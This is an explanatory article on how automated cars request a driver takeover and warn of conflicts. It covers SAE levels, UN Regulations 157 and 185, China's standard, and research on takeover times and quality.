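# Designing takeover requests and conflict warnings for automated cars

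## What takeover requests and conflict warnings are

A takeover request is a signal an automated car gives when the person in the driver's seat needs to start driving. It can be a chime, a flashing symbol, a spoken sentence, a shaking seat or a tug on the seat belt, and most designs combine several of these. Cars can now steer and brake unaided for long stretches of motorway, but only on some roads and in some weather. When a car reaches the limit of what it can handle, a person has to take over or the car has to stop. United Nations vehicle rules call the signal a transition demand and specify how it must work.

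A conflict warning shows or announces a conflict, a situation where the car and another road user or obstacle will collide unless one of them changes course or speed. An example is the beep and red symbol in an ordinary car when the vehicle in front brakes hard. This warning is not a takeover request, because the driver is already driving. A car can also request a takeover when there is no conflict, for example because its motorway exit is coming up. When a hazard is the reason for the request, one signal can be both, as in "Stopped vehicle ahead, take over."

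### Who is driving at Level 2 and Level 3

Engineers classify automated cars on a scale from SAE International, a vehicle industry standards body. The scale runs from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car can drive anywhere without a human driver. Handing control to a human mostly concerns Levels 2 and 3.

At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and is responsible throughout. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and General Motors' Super Cruise both require an attentive driver, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *GM Targets 'Eyes-Off' Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (2026). Some Level 2 systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel, which makes them easy to confuse with more advanced ones. BMW sells one that works hands-off on motorways at up to 130 km/h and lets the driver confirm a lane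 change with a glance, according to S&P Global (2026). Mercedes plans hands-off driving at the same speed, but drivers must stay mentally alert, according to Autohaus' *Autonom bis 130 km/h auf der Autobahn*. Carmakers often label such products "Level 2+" or "Level 2++" to advertise what the car can do, but the driver must still watch the road.

At Level 3 the car does all the driving under set conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when asked. BMW Group (2023) promoted its first Level 3 option as letting drivers turn to other activities in the car at up to 60 km/h. SAE calls a driver in this role a "fallback-ready user", who may read or watch a film but may not fall asleep or climb into the back. At Level 4 nobody has to be ready to take over. Within its set conditions, a Level 4 car, such as a robotaxi, must reach a safe stop without anyone's help.

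Liability shifts along with the driving. S&P Global's analysts place it on the driver at Level 2 and on the manufacturer at Level 3 and above. This greatly changes what a signal has to do. A conflict warning at Level 2 is a backup for a driver who should have noticed the hazard, whereas a takeover request at Level 3 has to regain the attention of someone who was allowed to look away. It may be the first thing that person has learned about the road in half an hour.

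Level 2 is by far the more common. Gasgoo's *Mandatory NOA Standards Loom* (2026) cites officials who said that about 61 million passenger cars in China had Level 2 functions by August 2026, as did 70.5% of new passenger cars sold that year. InsideEVs describes critics who think these supervised systems give people a false sense of security and leave them unready to step in.

### Operating conditions and where they end

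The "set conditions" of Level 3 are the roads, speeds, weather and traffic for which engineers designed the system, which they call its operational design domain. These conditions can be very narrow. Fortune (2024) reported that Drive Pilot, the Mercedes system that became the first Level 3 product on sale in the United States, worked only in heavy traffic, in daytime, below 40 mph (64 km/h), and on particular freeways in California and Nevada. It did not work in fog or on very wet roads. Mercedes put a sensor in the front wheel wells to detect water splashing off the tyres, according to Popular Science's *This new Mercedes self-driving system*.

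Each of those conditions is also a way for the automated driving to end, and some endings are much easier to foresee than others.

A planned limit is one the car can compute in advance from its map, its route or the clock. The standard example is a motorway exit. Others are the end of the approved road, or nightfall for a daytime-only system. GM's coming system has limits of this kind. *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford, 2026) cites reports from the system's first announcement that off-ramps and complex urban streets would still need a human driver. Because the car can compute these limits in advance, the designer can choose how early to signal. The car can give a first notice minutes ahead, giving the driver time to finish reading a paragraph, and make the request urgent only if the driver doesn't respond.

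An unplanned limit appears without notice, such as when a vehicle has stopped in the lane, roadworks have removed the lane markings, or spray from a sudden downpour blinds a camera. The car cannot issue a takeover request until its sensors detect the problem, so the driver has only the remaining distance to respond. Most of the difficulty in designing takeover requests comes from these cases.

A few limits fall between planned and unplanned. Rain may be forecast without anyone knowing the exact kilometre where the road will become too wet. A system that works only in traffic jams gradually leaves its operating conditions as the jam clears. Designers can treat such limits as half-planned and tell the driver early that a takeover request is likely.

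### A takeover, step by step

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 130 km/h on a motorway while the driver reads. The car's sensors detect a broken-down vehicle in the lane some way ahead, and the car issues a takeover request.

No one sells a car that allows this yet. The fastest Level 3 system sold so far worked only up to 95 km/h. But S&P Global's analysts note that UN rules now allow Level 3 driving at up to 130 km/h in countries that have adopted them, and the Chinese carmaker BYD has a permit to test at up to 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026). At 130 km/h a car covers 36 metres every second.

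The car issues a takeover request instead of simply braking because a car stopped in a live motorway lane is an obstacle to everyone behind it. Everyone is better off if the driver moves to the next lane in good time and does it well. If the driver does not respond to the request, the car stops automatically, which is called the minimum risk manoeuvre.

First the driver has to notice the signal. Someone absorbed in a book may not see a symbol on the instrument panel for a while, so makers use several signals at once. A reporter for Good Morning America who tried Drive Pilot described flashing red lights in the cabin, beeps that grew louder and a yank from the seat belt, with ten seconds to take over.

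Then the driver looks up, and their eyes refocus from a page half a metre away to the relevant part of the road, hundreds of metres ahead. Meanwhile, the driver has to put the book down, take hold of the wheel and find the pedals. A laptop on the knees takes longer to put aside than a phone.

The driver must then understand the scene, a step that pedal reaction times do not measure. They must work out which lane the car is in, that the vehicle ahead is stopped rather than slow, and whether anything is approaching fast in the next lane. The driver starts with none of this information, whereas someone who had been driving all along would already know most of it, including that a van had moved into the blind spot a few seconds earlier.

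The driver now chooses whether to brake in the lane or steer around the obstacle, then acts. Braking is simple but risks a collision from behind. Steering requires a gap, which the driver must already have looked for.

These steps overlap, and drivers do not always take them in order. A driver's hands can reach the wheel while their eyes are still searching the road. A startled driver may brake hard before understanding the situation, or swerve away from the obstacle without checking the mirror. In both cases the driver responds quickly but skips a step needed to respond safely.

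### Why people who have stopped driving do this badly

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, set out the underlying problem using industrial plants and some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers automate a process because they think the human operator is unreliable and inefficient, but then leave that operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Taking away the easy parts of the job also makes the hard parts harder.

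Bainbridge drew on wartime and post-war research on vigilance to argue that even a well-motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Supervising a good Level 2 car on an empty motorway is close to that task. Level 3 in one sense solves the problem by excusing the driver from watching, but the driver then lacks even a half-attentive picture of the road when the takeover request comes.

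Another is knowing the current state of things. An operator who controls a process by hand gradually builds up a sense of what it is doing and where it is heading. Bainbridge mentioned plant operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process before controlling it. The reporter in the Drive Pilot car had ten seconds. The comparison overstates the gap, because a motorway is simpler than a chemical works and an experienced driver can read one quickly, but the reporter still had little time to build up that sense.

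Loss of skill is the slowest of the problems to appear. Physical control skills decay without use, and Bainbridge pointed out that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned to do the work by hand. For now, her point matters less for drivers than it did for plant operators, because most people who have used a Level 3 car so far also drive themselves every day. It will matter more for someone who learned to drive in a car that did most of the steering.

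She also noticed that as automation becomes more reliable, operators intervene less often and so have less practice when an intervention matters. If a car requests a takeover only once a year, its driver may have nearly forgotten what the sound means.

Carmaker executives quoted in the Reuters story say that passing control back and forth between car and driver raises difficult questions of safety and liability. The danger extends beyond Level 3. In March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7, a Chinese electric sedan, crashed and killed its three occupants seconds after the driver had taken control from the assisted-driving system, according to Malay Mail's *China approves first two level-3 autonomous driving cars from state-owned automakers* (2025). One crash cannot establish what a better warning would have achieved, but this one shows that a driver can respond to a warning and still have no time to act.

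### Measuring a takeover

The time budget is the time between the takeover request and the moment the car reaches the hazard or the limit of its operating conditions. It depends on the system's design and its sensors. Takeover time is the time between the request and the driver's first deliberate control action. Researchers commonly count a small but definite turn of the wheel or press of the brake as that action. Takeover time is often a few seconds, but it varies a great deal with the driver and the situation.

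Time to collision is the time left before impact if both parties keep their present speed and course. It equals the gap divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. For the stopped vehicle, the closing speed is the car's own, so a gap of 361 metres at 130 km/h gives ten seconds. If the obstacle were a lorry moving at 80 km/h, the same gap would give 26 seconds. The time budget for a stopped vehicle equals the time to collision at the moment of the request. A request at a motorway exit has a time budget but no time to collision, since there is nothing to hit.

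The time to collision that remains when the driver acts fixes how hard the car must brake. To stop just short of a stationary obstacle, a car at speed *v* with time to collision *T* needs a steady deceleration of *v* / 2*T*. Suppose the time budget in the example is ten seconds, and the car holds 130 km/h until the driver brakes:

| Takeover time | Time to collision left | Distance left | Deceleration needed to stop |
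|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 8 s | 289 m | 2.3 m/s² |
| 4 s | 6 s | 217 m | 3.0 m/s² |
| 6 s | 4 s | 144 m | 4.5 m/s² |
| 8 s | 2 s | 72 m | 9.0 m/s² |

Drivers typically brake at 2 or 3 m/s² at the end of a slip road. A stop that requires 9 m/s² takes a good car's tyres near their limit on a dry road, and on a wet road the car would hit the obstacle. Cutting takeover time from eight seconds to six can therefore prevent a crash, while cutting it from four to two makes little difference to the driver. An average takeover time hides this, because the crash risk is concentrated among the slowest drivers.

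Takeover quality is how safely and smoothly the driver controls the car after taking over. Researchers measure it by collisions, steering, how hard the driver brakes, and safety margins, such as the smallest time to collision during the manoeuvre or how close the car came to traffic in the next lane. A driver who brakes after two seconds without checking the mirror, with a lorry close behind, has a shorter takeover time but a worse takeover than one who looks up, checks the mirror and moves smoothly into a gap after four seconds. Evidence that a signal makes people react faster is therefore not enough to show that it makes them safer.

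Those drivers differ in situation awareness, which is the driver's grasp of what is around the car, what it means and what will happen next. This definition follows the work of Mica Endsley, an American engineer who studied pilots. In the example, situation awareness means seeing the vehicle, realising that it is stationary, and foreseeing that the car in the next lane will be alongside in three seconds. Researchers cannot measure it from pedal and steering data, so they have to ask drivers what they saw or track where they looked.

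Carmakers work with the same quantities. *From 'hands-free' to 'eyes-off'* (St. John and Householder, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a simulator at GM's technical centre near Detroit that surrounds a real car with a projected world. Hundreds of volunteers have driven in it. GM's researchers have them play Candy Crush, because the phone game absorbs people, and then interrupt them. The researchers record gaze, heart rate and how many seconds a driver needs to take full control. Maureen August, who manages research there, wants the alert to come early enough, and also wants drivers to leave the car alone when it doesn't need help. A needless takeover puts an unprepared driver in charge of a situation the car could have handled.

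### Who sells Level 3 cars in late 2026

Almost no carmaker sells Level 3 systems, and the two that sold them in Germany, Mercedes and BMW, have pulled back. Mercedes won German approval for Drive Pilot at the end of 2021 and later raised its top speed there to 95 km/h, while BMW's system stayed at 60 km/h. InsideEVs reported that the revised S-Class would come without Drive Pilot, and heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reported that BMW was dropping its system from the updated 7 Series. The reasons were mostly commercial. S&P Global's analysts put the price at €6,000 to €7,000 for a feature that worked in few places and often switched itself off, and BMW's research chief, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was too low to make a profit. Mercedes also blamed having to get certified state by state in America, according to WardsAuto. Stellantis had already shelved its own Level 3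 programme in 2025.

Mercedes now plans to skip Level 3. Its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, told journalists that the early system had been of limited use and that he expects Level 4 cars after 2030, according to *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026) on the Chinese portal 凤凰网.

China is cautiously moving the other way. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved two electric sedans, one from Changan and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand, to drive at Level 3 in designated areas of Chongqing and Beijing, at up to 50 and 80 km/h respectively. The makers' own ride-hailing units operate the cars. In October 2026 the Associated Press wrote that no passenger car with eyes-off driving was in production, which is fair for cars that private buyers can order but overlooks these pilots. Volkswagen plans to put Level 3 in customers' cars in China in the second half of 2027, according to Carscoops' *Volkswagen’s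 Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See*. BYD has spoken of 2028. Chinese companies disagree about whether Level 3 is needed. Huawei says nobody can skip it, while XPENG and DeepRoute want to go straight to Level 4, according to Gasgoo's *L3 is essential for mass commercialization of autonomous driving in passenger vehicles* (2026).

GM's eyes-off system is due in 2028, first on the Cadillac Escalade IQ. Harber of GM gives the same date in *Building trust in eyes-off driving at GM*. In October 2026 the company said it would extend the system to pickups and other large SUVs, without giving a date. Sterling Anderson, its chief product officer, rejects the Level 3 label and says GM is building a car that can operate safely without a human standing by. If GM succeeds, a missed takeover request will matter less because the car will be able to operate safely without a response. The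 driver will still have to take the wheel at the off-ramp, so the car will still need a way to request a takeover.

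## What the law requires of a takeover request

A carmaker that wants to sell a Level 3 car in Europe or Japan has to design its takeover request to meet legal requirements. Most of these come from the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers "automated lane keeping systems", the regulators' name for Level 3 driving on motorways. The regulation came into force in January 2021 with a speed cap of 60 km/h, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it.

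The 01 series of amendments took effect in January 2023 and raised the speed cap to 130 km/h. A system may go above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself during a minimum risk manoeuvre. At any speed, it may drive only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited and the two directions of traffic are physically separated.

### When the request has to come

For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the request early enough that it can still stop before the exit if the driver never responds. It must wait at least ten seconds for the driver, during which it travels 361 metres at a steady 130 km/h. It then brakes at no more than about 4 m/s², the regulation's target for an ordinary minimum risk manoeuvre, which takes another 163 metres. The request must therefore come at least 524 metres before the exit. At 60 km/h, the minimum is 201 metres. A car that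 slows down while it waits can issue the request a little later.

The car must issue the request as soon as it detects an unplanned event. The regulation's examples include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry. The car must also issue a request immediately if a fault stops the system from meeting the regulation's requirements. The same applies if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second, unbuckles the seat belt, switches on the indicator or presses a pedal firmly enough.

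The car must keep driving throughout the request. It must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle without help, and if a collision is imminent it must brake as hard as necessary or, where appropriate, swerve. The ten seconds are therefore the minimum time the car must wait for the driver, not a guaranteed time budget. At 130 km/h the regulation allows sensors that reach only 150 metres, about four seconds of travel, so a request for a broken-down vehicle may come when the car already has to brake. A car that meets the regulation should still stop if the driver does not react.

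### From the first signal to the automatic stop

| Time since the request began | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Give a visual signal plus a sound, a touch signal or both. Show a picture of hands and a steering wheel. Stop films, games and other side tasks on the car's own screens. |
| 4 s at the latest | Escalate the request and include a touch signal, unless the car is standing still. Keep the request escalated until it ends. |
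| 10 s at the earliest | If the driver has not taken over, start the minimum risk manoeuvre, make the signals more urgent again and switch on the hazard lights. |
| After the stop | Switch the system off, keep the hazard lights on and stay put until the driver moves the car. Block the system until the driver has restarted the car. |

At the start of the request, an indicator close to the driver's line of sight must also change, for example by turning a different colour or blinking. Any blinking must be slow, to avoid alarming the driver unnecessarily. The rule about screens covers only the car's own displays, so it stops a film on the dashboard but not a driver reading a paperback or playing a game on a phone.

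The touch signal due by the fourth second can be constant or intermittent. The regulation does not specify where the driver should feel it, so the signal can come through the seat, belt or steering wheel, or from a short jolt of the brakes. The regulation also does not define escalation. A carmaker can add the touch signal from the start and escalate after two seconds.

A maker may let the car wait longer than ten seconds before it begins the manoeuvre, and the driver can still take over after that, so the ten seconds are not the driver's deadline, though people often describe them that way. It takes experiments to find out whether ten seconds is enough for someone deep in a book.

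The exception to the ten-second rule is a severe failure, after which the car may start the manoeuvre at once. Failed brakes, a lost power supply and a sudden loss of tyre pressure count as severe vehicle failures, but a single failed sensor does not normally count as a severe system failure. The maker must declare in advance which failures will trigger an immediate stop.

The car must choose the stopping place that carries the least risk in the circumstances, which may be a hard shoulder, a refuge or its own lane. If it needs to change lanes to get there, it should normally wait three seconds after the manoeuvre begins.

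### Checking that the driver can take over

A takeover request is useless if the driver is asleep, so the car must monitor the driver the whole time it is driving. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs have each shown, within the past 30 seconds, that the driver is available. The United Nations text gives as examples an input to a control that only the driver uses, blinking, eye closure, and a deliberate movement of the head or body. If the car cannot find two such signs, it must immediately give a distinctive warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request.

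Someone reading a novel passes this test easily, because readers blink and move. The test can be slow to detect a driver who has fallen asleep. A car that used the full 30 seconds and then the full 15 would issue its request 45 seconds after the driver's last detected movement. At 130 km/h, it would travel 1.6 kilometres in that time. Manufacturers may choose shorter intervals, and a car may treat the driver as unavailable at any time.

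The check at handover is stricter. When a driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a request, the car gives them control only if it confirms that they are attentive. It counts them as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, are looking at the mirrors, or have turned their head mainly towards the driving task. A manufacturer may use other criteria if it documents that they are equally safe.

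The driver can take over in two other ways. One is to press the off switch, which must be hard to press by accident and must work only when the driver has control of the steering. The other is to hold the wheel and steer, brake or accelerate. Steering input must pass a threshold of force and duration that depends partly on whether the driver is attentive, so the car can require a firmer turn from a driver who is still looking down.

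These rules partly deal with startled drivers who brake hard before they understand the scene. If the driver isn't holding the wheel, braking slows the car but does not switch the system off. The system keeps steering and issues a takeover request. It may also weaken or ignore driver input that would cause an imminent collision.

Once the driver has control, the car must not switch to a Level 2 mode that keeps steering or holding speed. It may gradually reduce its steering help to zero, and emergency braking and stability control stay on.

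These checks all measure posture and gaze, so a driver can pass them within a second of looking up without having realised that the vehicle ahead is stationary. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety campaign group, makes the same objection to the Level 2 rules in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, arguing that eye tracking cannot show whether a driver who faces the road is thinking about it.

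The car must also record every request, its cause, and how the driver switched the system off. The recorder's clock may be wrong by up to a second. Its data can usually show whether the car or the person was driving before a crash, but they give only a rough measure of takeover time.

### What a maker may design differently

Regulation 157 includes sample designs for its visual signals, such as a flashing red steering wheel with moving hands for the minimum risk manoeuvre. A maker may replace a sample with another visual design that drivers perceive equally well, if it can document this to the organisation that tests the car. This option does not cover the timings, the touch signal or the automatic stop. On a plain reading, the replacement must also still show hands and a wheel, because the regulation requires that picture separately from the sample drawing.

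Much else is up to the designer. Sounds must be "loud and clear", but the law sets no volume or pitch. Text is optional. The car must instruct the driver to take over, but it does not have to communicate why or where the hazard is.

Later amendments and proposals do not appear to concern the warning sequence. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulation, one supplement clarifies when the recorder logs an abandoned lane change, and a proposal for another would bring the text into line with UN drafting guidelines. In September 2026 Britain and Germany proposed changes to how makers prove that their safety management still complies. The Council of the EU listed Regulation 157 among the many that the UN might modify in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes that package, which covered roughly 90 regulations, as clarifications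 that keep existing rules applicable to automated vehicles.

Until 1 September 2027, countries that apply the regulation must still accept approvals issued under the original 2021 text before September 2023.

### The global rules adopted in 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes these rules, adopted a much broader framework. It covers systems at Level 3 and above, on any roads the manufacturer specifies, and consists of two texts with the same technical basis.

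Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for national rules under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road-safety regulator, each member should begin bringing some or all of it into national law. A member that decides it cannot must give the forum its reasons in writing.

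UN Regulation No. 185, like Regulation No. 157, falls under the 1958 agreement. Regulations under this agreement bind the countries that apply them, including the EU's members, Japan and South Korea, and those countries recognise one another's approvals (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July gave the parties six months to object. If more than one fifth of them do, the regulation will not take effect. Otherwise it takes effect at the end of January 2027. UN News had reported that it would take effect about a month after the June vote.

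The new framework separates features that need a "fallback user", as Level 3 does, from features that do not. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, a car that needs a fallback user must verify that this person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody responds, it must bring itself to a safe state, called a mitigated risk condition. The user counts as ready if "suitably engaged". Judging by the amendments that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the signs of engagement in the adopted text are contact with the steering wheel and a gaze directed at an area relevant to driving.

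The framework sets far fewer numerical requirements than Regulation 157. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft global regulation set no objective, quantitative performance requirements. Its rules are general, for example that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision".

Several governments think the rules on handover are not detailed enough. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed amendments to a working group that met in Sydney in October 2026. According to summaries by GlobalAutoRegs, a takeover request would have to use a visual signal plus sound or touch, and continue until the handover succeeds or ends. If the user did not start to re-engage within an expected time, the signals would have to grow stronger or more frequent, and they would have to include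 touch when an immediate response is necessary. The car would also have to suspend any side task that it provides. These requirements resemble those in Regulation 157, and the proposal to add them implies that the adopted text lacks them.

Other amendments in the set go further than Regulation 157. If there is too little time for a safe handover, the car would have to stop by itself instead of starting one. The car would give up control gradually as the user took over, and could take some back if the vehicle began to respond unsafely. The gaze test would accept several areas instead of one, which makes sense because a driver ought to be checking the mirrors. The user would have to be physically positioned to operate the controls, instead of having to touch the wheel.

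Under this change, an early notice would not count as the start of the handover. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the existing text does not clearly define when a car-initiated handover begins. Telling the driver about a motorway exit five minutes ahead might therefore legally begin the handover under the existing text.

The UN has adopted none of these amendments. A successor working group will hold its first session in The Hague starting on 7 December 2026, and its draft changes are due by January 2029. Until then, Regulation 157 sets the detailed UN requirements for a takeover request.

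### China and the United States

China has its own mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, for cars, buses and lorries at Levels 3 and 4. It was published on 30 July 2026, the day of the UN notice, and applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. A Level 3 car must monitor the driver's ability to take over, and if the driver fails to take over, it must carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre. GlobalAutoRegs lists the conditions for this manoeuvre. The car must be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic, but it may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The driver must be able to intervene throughout.

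The Chinese lane-change requirement is stricter than Regulation 157's, which covers only systems that go above 60 km/h. A traffic-jam system that stops in its lane when the driver doesn't respond could therefore be approved in Europe but not in China. The Chinese rule makes an unanswered request less dangerous because the car tries to stop out of traffic.

According to Inside Global Tech, the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving as of May 2026. The road-safety regulator is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on the interface between car and driver, and is taking comments until July 2027. GM could therefore launch its eyes-off system in 2028 with no federal rule on how the car requests a takeover.

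### Fixed rules or a safety case

Regulation 157 prescribes much of the design, whereas Regulation 185 requires the maker to submit a safety case, a documented argument made up of claims, reasons and evidence, for an authority to review. A maker might claim that drivers take over safely after its request, explain why, and support the claim with simulator studies, track tests and road trials. The maker must also audit its own safety management and report on how its cars perform in use. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the new texts rely on these instruments more than on strict tests with pass marks. China's delegate said the Chinese standard builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions.

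The best argument for fixed rules is that drivers move between cars. Someone who rents an unfamiliar car and first hears its takeover request at 130 km/h benefits if the picture and the order of signals match those in their own car. Fixed rules are also easy to check, since an examiner can time the four-second rule with a stopwatch, and they protect drivers from makers that trust their own designs on weak evidence. But a car can meet all the rules and still produce bad takeovers, because the warning sequence includes no measure of takeover quality. The required times also suit some situations better than others. The ten-second minimum is the same at 60 km/h and 130 km/h, although the car travels more than twice as far in that time at the higher speed.

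A safety case can cover designs that no regulator has foreseen, such as a car for city streets or one without a steering wheel, where a picture of hands on a wheel would make no sense. It also requires the maker to show that people cope with the request, which is harder than showing that the seat vibrates on time.

It is difficult to decide how much evidence is enough. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance on what counts as sufficient testing of the fallback response. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises the revised version, which calls for makers to justify their choice and number of scenarios but no longer mentions the number of users or statistical methods for choosing a sample size. This is a serious gap for takeover requests, because a small sample may include none of the slow drivers who are most likely to crash. GlobalAutoRegs also reports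 that Britain has found requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching provision for assessing them.

The two approaches overlap in practice. Regulation 157 already lets a maker choose which signs of availability to monitor, provided it documents why they work. The October amendments would add a minimum warning sequence to Regulation 185, which relies on a safety case. That combination looks sensible for takeover requests. Requiring signals to two senses, an escalation and a pause in any film the driver is watching restricts a maker's design very little. The safety case can then deal with timing, which depends on speed, sensors and the driver. The amendments leave timing open by requiring escalation after "an expected time", where Regulation 157 sets four seconds. The new working group's terms of reference require proposals to be performance-based and technology-neutral, so fixed numbers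 like those in Regulation 157 may be hard to add.

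## Choosing how early to warn

Regulation 157 requires a Level 3 car to wait at least ten seconds for its driver to take over. Designers still have to work out how long people need, and how far ahead the car must detect a problem to give them that time. People who get too little time grab the wheel before they have understood the road, while those who get far too much look up, find nothing to do and may go back to what they were doing.

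### How long drivers take

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews the research on how early to warn. The team, from Delft University of Technology, searched two databases for English-language papers published from 2010 to 2025 and found 277 records. Removing 74 duplicates and 103 off-topic papers left 100, six of which were themselves reviews. The researchers compared the studies in words and tables and did not pool the numbers, partly because some of those six reviews had already done so. Their review is therefore a good guide to how time budgets relate to outcomes, but a weaker guide to the size of any single effect.

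Researchers measure takeover time from the request but disagree about when it ends. Some stop timing when the driver's hands reach the wheel. Liang and colleagues kept only studies that timed drivers until they made a deliberate input, usually a steering angle of more than 2 degrees or more than 10% of the brake pedal's travel. Drivers return their hands to the wheel at much the same speed in every situation, probably by reflex, so stopping there hides most of the differences that matter.

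In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Du and colleagues, 2021), which uses the same data, makes clear that each mean is for a group of people in one experimental condition. One group therefore averaged 19.79 seconds, and some of its members probably took longer.

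Traffic and side tasks explain part of the spread in takeover times. In results tabulated by the review, Körber and colleagues gave drivers seven seconds to take over. Younger drivers without a side task took 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in dense traffic. When Li and colleagues interrupted people who were reading, younger drivers averaged 3.6 seconds and older drivers 4.3. In Körber's study, however, older drivers were as quick as younger ones. Liang and colleagues count 23 factors that affect takeover time. They doubt that anyone can isolate each one, because the factors affect one another and every laboratory sets up its experiment differently.

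Favarò and colleagues collected 1,143 takeovers in real cars that four manufacturers had reported, and the review calculates an average time of 1.14 seconds from them, less than half the figure in the meta-analysis. Liang and colleagues treat the difference as a reason for caution about simulator results. Another likely reason for the difference is that test drivers are employed to watch the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone reading at Level 3 would take over.

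### Five seconds against seven

Many later experiments took their time budget from *Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013), a study in a BMW simulator of how late a car can call back a driver who has stopped watching. Thirty-two BMW employees travelled at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. The researchers told them the automation was flawless and gave them a visual search task on a tablet or a centre-console screen.

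After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved aside and revealed a crash in the lane. At that moment the car requested a takeover with a tone and a symbol. Half of the participants had five seconds to the crash, or 167 metres, and the other half had seven, or 233 metres. A separate group drove the same road by hand without any warning. The researchers excluded four people who had been paying extra attention to the road, which left 28 in the automated groups.

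| | Five-second budget | Seven-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| First braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Time left at first braking | 2.9 s | 3.9 s |
| Average peak acceleration after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration when driving by hand | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers given five seconds' warning reacted a second sooner than those given a longer warning, but still had a second less left to act. A driver who began braking at the average time had to decelerate at 5.7 m/s² to stop before the crash with the shorter warning, and at 4.3 m/s² with the longer one.

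People with less time also braked more and steered less. Drivers who have not yet decided what to do often brake, because slowing down gives them more time to decide. Three people in the five-second group made needless full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Drivers with five seconds looked in the mirrors and over their shoulders less, and even with seven seconds only a minority looked over the shoulder. The researchers had kept the middle lane empty, so a missed check did no harm, but on a busy motorway it could cause a collision.

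Drivers take over quickly when the time budget is short, but they react to the obstacle, which they can see at a glance, and skip the slower checks of what is behind and alongside them.

The difference in peak acceleration between the five- and seven-second groups could easily be chance (p = 0.42). There is much stronger evidence that even the seven-second group manoeuvred more roughly than people who had been driving manually all along and had only five seconds. Gold and colleagues noted that seven seconds did not make up for having looked away, yet it became a common time budget in later experiments.

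Danger can also keep growing after the driver has acted. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examined 6,206 takeovers from Level 2 systems on real roads. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of those, the smallest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. Where drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. These drivers had a duty to watch the road and often took over without any request, so the timings do not transfer directly to Level 3. But a Level 3 driver's braking also takes time to work, so the time budget has to cover it.

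### Drivers who are in no hurry

Most handovers need not be emergencies, since a motorway trip normally ends at an exit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, found that researchers had paid little attention to these routine handovers. They tested 26 people aged 20 to 52 in simulated driving at 70 mph (113 km/h), according to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. Without urgency, the drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control.

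A side task lengthened these times. In The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, Stanton urges designers to allow for the full range of responses instead of the mean or median. The researchers also warn against using studies of emergencies to set the lead time for routine handovers.

The driver who took 25.7 seconds may not have needed that long, since people with no reason to hurry can finish a sentence and put the book away. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* that drivers without time pressure take 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer (median) to take over, depending on how engaged they are in a task. Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis found that people with longer time budgets take longer and perform better. Takeover time depends partly on how much time the car allows, so a time measured in one situation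 is not a fixed property of drivers.

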